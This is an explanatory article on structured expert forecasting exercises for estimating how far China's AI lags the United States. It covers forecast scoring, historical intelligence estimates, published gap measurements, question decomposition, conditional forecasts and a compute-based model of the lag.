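# Structured expert exercises for forecasting rival states' AI development

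## What these exercises are and how their forecasts are judged

A structured expert exercise is a planned procedure for getting forecasts from people who know a subject. Governments and research institutes use these exercises to estimate how fast a rival state's AI will advance. The rival is usually China, as seen from the United States.

Whether an American administration should tighten export controls on AI chips, or slow its own companies' most advanced work, depends on how advanced Chinese AI will be in about two years. It depends above all on the lag, the time between one state reaching a level of AI capability and its rival reaching it. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would put the rival ahead if the lead were only three months. Because export controls are meant to lengthen the lag, officials need one forecast with the controls and one without. Sarma,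 Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy institute RAND, argue that officials have underused forecasts partly for this reason, since a 20% probability on its own gives them little indication of whether a given action would change it.

### The parts of an exercise

These exercises use three techniques. The first is elicitation, a set procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from experts. Organisers give the experts precisely worded questions and usually a common packet of evidence. Each expert returns a probability or a range, with reasons, sometimes more than once. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer anonymously in rounds. The organisers then combine the answers into a single forecast, called an aggregate, and record who disagreed and why.

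A shared model is one explicit calculation, such as a spreadsheet or a simulation, that every participant can see. The experts estimate its inputs: how many advanced chips the rival can buy, smuggle or make, what share of them goes into training new systems, and how quickly its algorithms improve. The calculation turns these estimates into a projected path that ends in a date or a lag. It also shows which inputs change the result most, which is often more useful than the date. For example, two experts whose estimates of the lag differ by a year may find that they disagree only about how many chips the rival can smuggle.

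In a wargame, people play the opposing decision-makers, and their choices change the situation they face next. The designers supply a starting situation, roles, and a way to decide the result of each move, which gamers call adjudication. They get back a set of moves and the players' reasons for them, but not a probability. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, wrote that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game increases understanding. Twenty years earlier, Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, had assessed games as a forecasting tool and found that their promise was unrealised and that methods of validation, among other things, still had to be worked out.

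In principle, expert elicitation, modeling and gaming can form a cycle. Experts estimate the model's inputs, and the model is used to set the game's opening position and help adjudicate play. Players then try moves that the model didn't include, and the experts estimate again. In practice, people have combined two of the methods at a time or run them within the same organization.

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise assumed the rival's progress, which a forecasting exercise should estimate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor. In the first turn, intelligence reports told them that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, within 12 months. In the second,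 a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, but the scenario's designers had chosen the 12-month figure.

Other efforts get closer on one side or another:

- The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a scenario, a quantitative timelines forecast and a tabletop exercise (a wargame run as a guided discussion). Its timelines are dates for AI milestones, though, and a date for a milestone is not a lag between states.
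- Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, link scenarios to crowd forecasts, which pool the probabilities of many volunteers on an open platform. Their procedure breaks each scenario into drivers and observable signals, turns the signals into questions with a definite answer, and feeds the resulting probabilities back into the scenarios. They present it as exploratory.
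- *Quantified Collective Intelligence*, a similar framework joining scenarios, experts and forecasters, had "only been trialed a few times" when its developers posted it for comment.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) more modestly proposes that working intelligence analysts add forecasting to the scenario planning and red teaming (arguing from the adversary's side) they already do. Defence researchers outside AI have more practice at combining methods. The War on the Rocks article *When the world's at stake* describes planned cycles of research in which, for example, an office runs a game to find promising technologies and then models the best of them.

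The US government has paid for at least the elicitation part of such an exercise. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting programme, gathered probabilities from several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public. In 2024, it collected predictions for a government client on security topics including China's AI technology, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*. The programme has since ended, and its site is now a read-only archive.

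None of these projects runs all three parts as a loop to forecast a rival's AI, so none can show that the full loop improves accuracy. Any argument that it does has to rely on evidence about the individual parts.

### How good the methods are now

Sarma and colleagues broadly survey methods for forecasting AI in general, covering expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends. Nearly all the forecast dates have moved earlier. The median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. On Metaculus, an open forecasting platform, the crowd's date for AGI moved from about 2070, as of 2020, to about 2033 by early 2026, under a definition that is easier to meet than most.

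Sarma and colleagues rate that direction of movement as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. Wording alone can change the dates greatly. When the 2023 survey asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score forecasts of when it will. The reviewers cite an older analysis of 95 AI predictions in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

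The review also treats agreement between methods as a reason for more confidence, because the methods are independent. That seems too generous, since the review also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors. Metaculus volunteers and analysts who use computing models have probably also looked at the same charts.

The review is not a systematic one, and language models wrote most of the prose, with the researchers directing, checking and revising it. It also explicitly excludes comparisons of different countries' AI capabilities, so its criticism of AGI date forecasts does not automatically apply to forecasts of the lag. If progress everywhere is slower than experts expect, the American and Chinese dates will both be later, but the lag between them may hardly change. But the lag depends on export controls, espionage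 and secrecy, which mostly don't matter when forecasting the world's first AGI.

### Scoring a forecast

When a question settles, meaning that someone can decide the outcome by criteria fixed beforehand, the standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions, so a lower score is better.

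Suppose the question is whether a Chinese company will release, by the end of 2027, a model that matches the best American score on a named test. One analyst says 20%, another says 60%, and it does not happen. The first scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. If it had happened, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

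The error is squared to reward honesty. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Stating a more cautious or more dramatic estimate than *p* can therefore only make the expected score worse.

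A single average score does not separate two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the things a person calls 80% likely should occur. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The example below compares three invented forecasters on the same ten events, five of which happened.

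| Question | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | yes | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 6 | no | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.25** | **0.16** | **0.16** |

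Ana is perfectly calibrated, since half of her 50% events happened, but her forecasts are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, since four of his five 80% events happened and one of his five 20% events did. His forecasts do separate the events, with two mistakes. Chloe sorts every event correctly but is very underconfident, because everything she called 60% happened and nothing she called 40% did. She and Ben get the same score, although his errors are in sorting and hers are in calibration. A client who knew this could move Chloe's probabilities closer to 0% and 100% and have the best forecasts of the three.

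Ten questions work as an illustration but are too few to judge how well someone forecasts. Ben's record is this tidy partly by luck. Even when a forecaster's 80% probabilities are exactly right, exactly four out of five such forecasts will come true only about 41% of the time.

A single question cannot show whether an analyst is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 60% chance happen six times in ten. The second analyst, who said 60% about the Chinese model, scored badly, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% events fail to happen four times in ten. The outcome is slight evidence for the first analyst's forecast on that question, since it was twice as likely under that forecast as under the second analyst's. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single case. This problem is constant in rival-state forecasting because the questions officials care about most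 are few and slow to settle.

Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for scores, though a tempting one when few scores are available. Suppose five experts give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for an event that later happens. Their average forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. If they discuss it and all settle on 50%, the report to the minister looks far more confident, but the group's forecast still scores 0.25. The average individual score improves from 0.33 to 0.25 because the extreme answers have disappeared, so a study that reports only individual scores could count this as a success even though the forecast given to the minister has not changed. If the group had instead settled on 30%, perhaps because its most senior member argued well, its score would have worsened to 0.49 despite the consensus.

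### Four things called iteration

Advocates of these exercises often say that forecasts improve with repetition. This can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In a feedback round, experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. They get no new evidence, so any gain in accuracy has to come from pooling what they already knew or from catching mistakes. The danger is that their answers converge while becoming less accurate.

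An update is a revision that forecasters make weeks or months later because something has happened. Updating should improve accuracy almost automatically, since a forecast made closer to the event draws on more information. Evaluators can therefore easily credit the updating procedure with gains that come from the later date. A fair test compares the updated forecast with a new one-off judgement made on the same day.

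Learning from scored results means that forecasters change their habits after seeing how they did on settled questions, or that organisers give more weight to people with good records. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which tracking accuracy identified people and methods that clearly beat the baselines. On whether forecasters improve, they describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which several groups forecast AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, almost everyone underestimated progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on other subjects) kept guessing too low. Because scores can accumulate only as fast as questions settle, Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on AI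 milestones six to 24 months away.

Revising the model means changing the calculation itself, by adding or dropping a factor or by estimating a quantity in a new way. This can happen without any news, but in practice it is hard to separate from updating. When the AI Futures Project revised its timelines in 2026, it shortened its estimate of how long AI systems take to double the length of coding task they can handle. It cited two pieces of news, a faster trend in a new version of the measurements and new models that kept to the fast trend, as well as further analysis of data it already had. In the same revision Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lowered one of his requirements for automating coding because a single new model had impressed him. He had required an AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that to one year. If the new dates prove more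 accurate than the old ones, it will be hard to tell which of these changes improved them.

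## Turning a rival's AI progress into questions that can be settled

A rival's technology is harder to forecast than one's own. The rival keeps its work secret and sometimes lies about it. Forecasters may assume that the rival reasons as they do, an error that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Their employers may also benefit from a particular forecast. American estimates of Soviet weapons during the Cold War suffered from all these problems.

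### Three estimates of Soviet weapons

On 20 September 1949, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union had already tested its bomb on 29 August. Secrecy had hidden the fact that Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. An estimate of how long a country needs to invent something will be too long if the country can copy it. AI forecasters face the same difficulty. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

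The "missile gap" was an error in the other direction. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. In February 1960, the American intelligence agencies jointly projected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles of its own, usually argued for higher numbers than the Army and Navy. By September 1961, satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. Khrushchev's bluff had worked partly because of mirror-imaging. American analysts expected Moscow to build its first intercontinental missile in quantity as soon as it could, but Soviet leaders deployed only a few of that clumsy model and waited for a better one.

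In 1976, after critics complained that the CIA was underrating Soviet ambitions, its director let panels of outsiders write competing estimates from the same secret files. The best-known panel, Team B, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders, like American ones, thought a nuclear war unwinnable. Team B's own forecasts were too high. It expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as the Soviet Union had built by then. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might be in service anyway, a claim that no observation could count against. The organisers had picked people known for a dark view of Soviet intentions, so Team B was hardly an independent check.

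Analysts can't correct for these errors by always leaning towards alarm, since the atomic bomb came earlier than they expected, while the missiles and bombers came later or in smaller numbers. People remember these estimates because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often intelligence forecasts fail.

### A scored record of intelligence forecasts

Finding that out requires collecting ordinary forecasts and scoring them. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. They took 3,881 judgements from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. About 60% were plain forecasts that something would or wouldn't happen. The rest explained events or predicted what would follow if some condition held. In the internal versions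 of the reports, the analysts had put numbers on most of the plain forecasts, using a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. Two experts from outside the division then worked out what had happened.

Mandel and Barnes ended up with 1,514 forecasts that they could score. The average Brier score was 0.074, where answering 50% every time would get 0.25. They also split the score into parts:

0.240 (variance) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

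The baseline is the error score of a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened. The analysts removed about three quarters of that error by separating the events that happened from those that didn't, though imperfect calibration added a little back. Senior analysts separated the two groups better than junior ones did. Overall, 94% of the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

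The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes tried a simple correction, raising every 75% to 90%, lowering every 25% to 10%, and so on. This reduced the average miscalibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, they derived the correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

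In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the Canadian questions were very hard. Their research group had won the IARPA forecasting tournament, where its best teams got scores similar to the Canadian ones over similar periods. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% looked less than a year ahead, and more than half scored 0 or 0.01, which requires a nearly certain answer that turns out right. Experts rated the questions' difficulty after the events, when something that didn't happen can look as if it was never likely. Tetlock and Mellers gave the example of a question about a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea by a certain date. Anyone who gave it a low probability gets a good score if no clash happens by then, even if one trigger-happy junior officer could have started the fighting.

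A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It again found good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. Forecasts presented as key judgements were as accurate as the rest, which is some evidence that easy, minor forecasts had not raised the average, although key judgements can also be easy. The forecasts concerned politics in the Middle East and Africa within the next year, so they are weak evidence of how well analysts could forecast a secretive technology programme two years ahead.

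The Canadian record is more directly useful as a warning about wording. Of the 2,315 plain forecasts, 372 had no number because the analyst used wording as vague as "could" or "might", and another 381 had outcomes that the outside experts couldn't clearly classify. So about a third of the forecasts couldn't be scored straightforwardly, even though the analysts generally meant to be specific.

### What "ahead in AI" can mean

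Claims that one country is ahead in AI are usually vague. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be, and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks they mix the gap in capabilities with other supposed Chinese advantages, and often mistake ambitions for achievements or resources for useful capabilities.

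A forecaster could choose at least five quantities, and a country can lead on one while trailing on another:

- The lag of the best public model is the easiest to measure, because outsiders can run the same tests on both countries' models.
- The compute stock is the total power of the AI chips a country's developers can use. A question about it has to say whether rented chips count, since Chinese companies have for some time rented computing capacity from data centres elsewhere in Asia, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes.
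- Domestic chip output is what a country could still add to that stock if imports stopped. It depends on factory equipment, above all on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.
- Adoption means how widely people and companies use a country's AI. In an earlier evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported adoption separately from performance. DeepSeek trailed on both, yet its products were helping to increase the worldwide use of Chinese models quickly.
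- Secret state projects may be what officials fear most, but no public test covers them. Outsiders have to infer them from things like power supplies, purchases and staff movements, all of which a government can disguise.

In Stanford University's AI Index, which country leads depends on the measure. Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the index reports that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance. The United States led in the number of models and in private investment, while China led in publications and robots.

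The choice also mattered before the models were this close. Dohmen (2024), in *Assessing China's AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities*, reports on a workshop where participants said China's position depended entirely on the lens used. Even for models alone, estimates at the time put China six to 24 months behind. The head of one Chinese start-up said his company was six to nine months behind the American leaders, and Alibaba's chairman said Chinese companies were possibly two years behind.

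### Measurements of the China gap

Since then, measurement has replaced some of the guesswork. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of model capability. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. CAISI and its British counterpart also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a comparison by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

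| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and the best American models at hacking, July 2026 | 17 against 28.5 steps of a 32-step attack |
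| Mint | Leading scores on a test called LiveBench, September 2026 | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | Leading scores on the Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 47 against 65 points |

Epoch's four-month figure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, whatever country they come from, so it isn't a newer estimate of the China gap. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch's data also include a closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and an open American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Tom's Hardware mixes the two comparisons when it starts from an estimate that open-weight models are three to six months behind and goes on to discuss how much further behind Chinese models might fall.

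CAISI's estimate rests on a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and test items as exam questions, and gives each model a capability θ and each item a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the item is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI uses a statistical fit to find the values that best match all the results, then puts the capabilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the items that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. The eight-month figure is the approximate time between the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 and that of DeepSeek's model, which performed about as well.

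The same model looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report. The choice of tests can easily make that much difference. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78% on a non-public programming test that CAISI built. CAISI's comparison is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers had less chance to prepare for the tests that weren't public. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes rules on Chinese access to chips, so committing to the tests in advance protects against its own incentives as well as DeepSeek's.

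The Kimi K3 evaluation was narrower and did not estimate a lag in months. Kimi K3 got through fewer steps of the simulated attack on a company network, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a second test of 41 exercises, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 exercises on average. A country could be close in general ability but well behind in a particular skill that worries officials, or the reverse.

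Percentages and rankings are harder to turn into a lag. The 3% gap on LiveBench is the difference between 81.1 and 83.4, which doesn't show how long the last few points take to gain. Two months later, the leading Chinese model was 28% below the leading American one on the Artificial Analysis index, but that index uses different tests, its makers had just changed it, and new American models had come out. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth between July and September because newer models overtook it.

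Even a lag in months needs a definition, because companies release models at intervals and their scores seldom match exactly. Suppose the leading country releases models that score 100 in January and 110 in July, and the rival releases one that scores 105 in December. The rival is 11 months behind if measured from the January model, five if measured from the July model, and eight if measured from the point where a straight line between them reaches 105. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitting smooth lines to both countries' results, which avoids the jumps between releases but makes the answer depend on the fit.

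Gaps in scores don't convert neatly into time either. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would take about seven months to rise eight points, the average gap between open and closed models, yet Epoch measures the lag as four months. Both figures can be right if the frontier has recently risen faster than its average rate, because just after a jump the gap in scores is wide even though the leader was at the follower's level not long ago.

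All these lags measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. How long China will take to reach today's American level is a separate question, which nobody can settle until a Chinese model gets there. The two times will differ if China speeds up or if American companies make distillation harder.

### From a scenario to dated questions

Officials usually ask broad questions, such as whether China will catch up, rather than when a model will reach a given score. Decomposition means breaking a broad question into narrow ones that can be settled, then using their answers to address the broad one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, tried this on a crowd forecasting platform called Foretell.

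*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) sets out the procedure. They began with scenarios for 2025 that combined two uncertainties: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise, and whether the AI industry would boom. For each scenario they listed drivers, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it. One driver was increasing tension, which nobody can observe directly, so they chose four indicators of it: trade between the two countries, a type of visa granted to Chinese citizens, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. They turned each indicator into a dated question, such as the value of US–China trade in 2021. At the time, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to answer such questions.

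To recombine the answers, Page and colleagues had to put dollars, visas and flights on a common scale. They extended each indicator's past trend and measured how far the crowd's forecast departed from it. They then divided that difference by the trend's 95% confidence interval, so that a surprise counted for more if the indicator was normally steady. The crowd expected $505 billion of trade in 2021, which was $142 billion below the trend. Dividing that by the interval of $156 billion gives about 0.9. The other three indicators came to 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for tension was about 0.6, a moderate rise above the trend.

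That average gives each indicator the same weight. If trade counts for half and airspace for a tenth, the result is 0.8. Page and colleagues did not combine the drivers into a number for each scenario, because with so few indicators a second round of weighting would have magnified the errors. For example, the growth of remote technology work had a departure of 5.2, while no other driver went above 0.6. Its only indicator was job advertisements for remote software engineers, so a simple average across drivers would have mostly measured those advertisements. Instead, they looked at which drivers pointed to which scenario, and concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

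The weights reflect beliefs about what causes what, which a crowd's forecasts can't settle. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, separated disagreements about forecasts from disagreements about causes in a study of relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. He asked 17 people with a professional interest in the subject to forecast 19 indicators and to say how each underlying factor would affect the relationship. Ten expected the relationship to improve and seven didn't. The optimists predicted higher revenue for the big technology companies than the pessimists did, and the crowd sided with the pessimists. But nearly half of the optimists also thought a stronger technology sector would improve relations, and none of the pessimists did, so agreeing on the revenue forecast would not have resolved their disagreement about how revenue would affect relations.

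INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland, replaced Foretell, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative later replaced INFER. RAND (2025) wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but closed the platform the next year. RAND lists 409 published questions in the archive, 298 of them scored. The archive is a useful record of how well a crowd answers narrow questions, but it doesn't show whether those questions were good substitutes for the broad ones clients had asked.

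RAND still offers decomposition as a service, using commercial platforms or panels of experts. In its example, a client deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland needs the probability that Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027. One of the narrower questions is how long Russia will take to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends.

RAND still offers integrated strategic forecasting, which it developed with Metaculus. Organisers choose questions for their value of information, meaning how much an answer could change the decision, and this addresses some of Foretell's weaknesses. If officials would keep export controls whatever happened to Chinese robot sales, the organisers drop the question about robots. They also return to the scenario when an answer surprises them, and time their briefings to fit the client's planning cycle. Both steps seem sensible, but they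 leave the weighting to judgement.

### One scenario as three questions

Suppose officials are worried that export controls will stop working by the end of 2028, because China will be training models close to the American frontier on its own chips. The drivers are the quality of Chinese models, the supply of Chinese chips, and access to foreign ones. An organiser might turn them into these questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2028:

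1. Will CAISI publish an estimate that puts the best Chinese model less than four months behind the American frontier?
2. Will a Chinese developer with a model in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index state that it trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips?
3. Will American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through other Asian countries still be in force?

If a crowd answers 25%, 40% and 80%, multiplying the answers gives an 8% chance that all three events happen, but that is correct only if the events are independent. These clearly aren't, because good Chinese chips would make a short lag more likely and might also persuade Washington to drop rules that no longer achieved anything. The three answers alone are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 25%. An organiser could narrow this range by asking for conditional forecasts. The crowd might give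 40% for the chips, 50% for a short lag if the chips succeed, and 70% for the rental limits if both of the others happen. Multiplying these gives 14%, nearly twice the first result, even though the crowd's original three forecasts haven't changed.

The questions also leave out part of the scenario. All three could resolve "yes" while American companies kept far better models unreleased, or while the Chinese model's scores came from distillation. The second question would resolve "no" if a developer used only Chinese chips but didn't disclose it, and so would the first if CAISI stopped publishing lags. An organiser can name a substitute source in advance, but a question about a secretive rival will often depend on what the rival chooses to announce. The scenario also made a causal claim, that controls would cease to matter, which the questions can't test because they establish only whether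 certain things had happened by the same date.

### Conditional questions

Organisers ask two conditional questions about export controls: how likely is China to match the best American model within two years if the United States lifts its controls on AI chips, and how likely if it keeps them? They cancel the question whose condition turns out false, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

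Suppose an expert gives China a 60% chance of catching up if the controls are lifted and a 30% chance if they stay. If the controls stay and China doesn't catch up, the second forecast scores 0.09 and the first is never scored. The expert's advice was that lifting the controls would add 30 percentage points to China's chances, but no outcome can confirm or refute that, because we only see what happens under one of the two policies. Mandel and Barnes's study didn't test conditional forecasts either. They made up 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports, but the analysts put no numbers on them, and the study left them out.

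Scoring an expert on many conditional questions whose conditions came true would show whether the expert is calibrated on those questions, but it wouldn't establish the effect of a policy, because governments don't choose policies at random. Consider an example with two equally likely worlds, in which the controls have no effect on whether China catches up. China's chance of catching up is 70% in the first world, where its chips are good, and 10% in the second, where they are poor. Officials are more willing to lift controls that have already failed, so they lift them 80% of the time in the first world and 20% of the time in the second. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should then give China a 58% chance if the controls are lifted and 22% if they stay. An official who took that difference as the effect of the controls would wrongly conclude that they lower China's chance by 36 percentage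 points.

Organisers can reduce this problem by describing the condition more precisely, such as by asking what would happen if a court struck down the controls for reasons unrelated to China. They can also ask about an early effect, such as how many more chips Chinese companies would buy in the following six months. Experts' answers to such questions are better evidence about the policy, although forecasts still can't be scored if their condition isn't met.

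The effects of real policy changes are just as hard to determine afterwards. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Over the same period, American companies released stronger models and made distillation harder, and Artificial Analysis revised its index, which lowered Chinese models' standing. If the lag does grow, a forecaster who had predicted a longer lag under tighter rules could claim success, but nobody will be able to measure what the lag would have been under the old rules.

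## The shared quantitative model

An explicit calculation can show what an expert must believe to expect export controls to change the lag. Someone who says that limits on rented chips will set China back by a year is making claims about how many chips Chinese companies rent, what share of their total computing power those chips provide, and how closely progress follows computing power. A shared model puts these steps in order so that each participant can give a number for each.

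Most such models start from computing power, usually called compute, because people can count chips, at least roughly. Governments can also control chips more easily than ideas. Nick Brown, who co-wrote a report on chipmaking tools discussed below, makes that case in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*.

### From chips to a training run

The first step is to add up the rival's chips. They come from several sources and differ greatly in speed, so modellers convert them to a common unit, usually the Nvidia H100, a chip that came out in 2022. If *N* is the number of working chips from one source and *p* is the performance of each relative to an H100, the total stock is

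*S* = *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + *N*₃*p*₃ + *N*₄*p*₄

Here is an invented rival:

| Source | Chips | Performance of each | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 600,000 |
| Legally imported | 500,000 | 0.4 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled | 200,000 | 1.0 | 200,000 |
| Rented abroad | 500,000 | 2.0 | 1,000,000 |
| **Total** | | | **2,000,000** |

The breakdown is made up, but the total is realistic. In October 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated China's stock at around a million H100 equivalents, plus almost another million that Chinese companies could access in Southeast Asian data centres. He estimated the American stock at more than 30 million and said everyone's numbers were hazy.

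The second step is to estimate the largest training run, since that does most to determine how good the best model is. Its compute is

*T* = *S* × *f* × *P* × *u* × *d*

where *f* is the share of the stock that goes into the run, *P* is the peak speed of an H100 (about 10¹⁵ operations a second), *u* is utilisation and *d* is the running time in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If the invented rival uses 5% of its stock at 40% utilisation for 100 days, then

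*T* = 2,000,000 × 0.05 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The 5% may look low, but the other chips are serving customers, running experiments or sitting in competing companies' data centres.

The third step accounts for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Effective compute is *E* = *T* × *A*, where *A* is the algorithmic gain since some base year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, *A* grows by a factor of nearly three a year, though the paper's range of five to 14 months corresponds to factors from 5.3 down to 1.8.

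The last step is to assume that two models with the same effective compute are equally capable. This is the most doubtful step, because it implies that a developer can make up for any shortage of chips with good enough algorithms. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, thinks that chips and algorithms can't replace each other at the frontier.

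### From compute to lag

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and algorithms improve by a factor of *a* a year for both sides. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of *ga* a year. The lag *L* is how far back one has to go to find the leader with the effective compute that the rival has now, so (*ga*)^*L* has to equal the ratio between them. Taking logarithms gives

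*L* = ln(*E*_leader / *E*_rival) / ln(*ga*)

For example, suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured for the largest training runs. If algorithms didn't improve, the rival would be ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.4 years behind. If they improved threefold a year for both sides, it would be ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months.

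Progress that both sides share helps the rival because it now has better algorithms than the leader had ten months ago, though fewer chips. The Cipher Brief quotes James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, on the same effect. He says that pushing the frontier takes more and more compute, while the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

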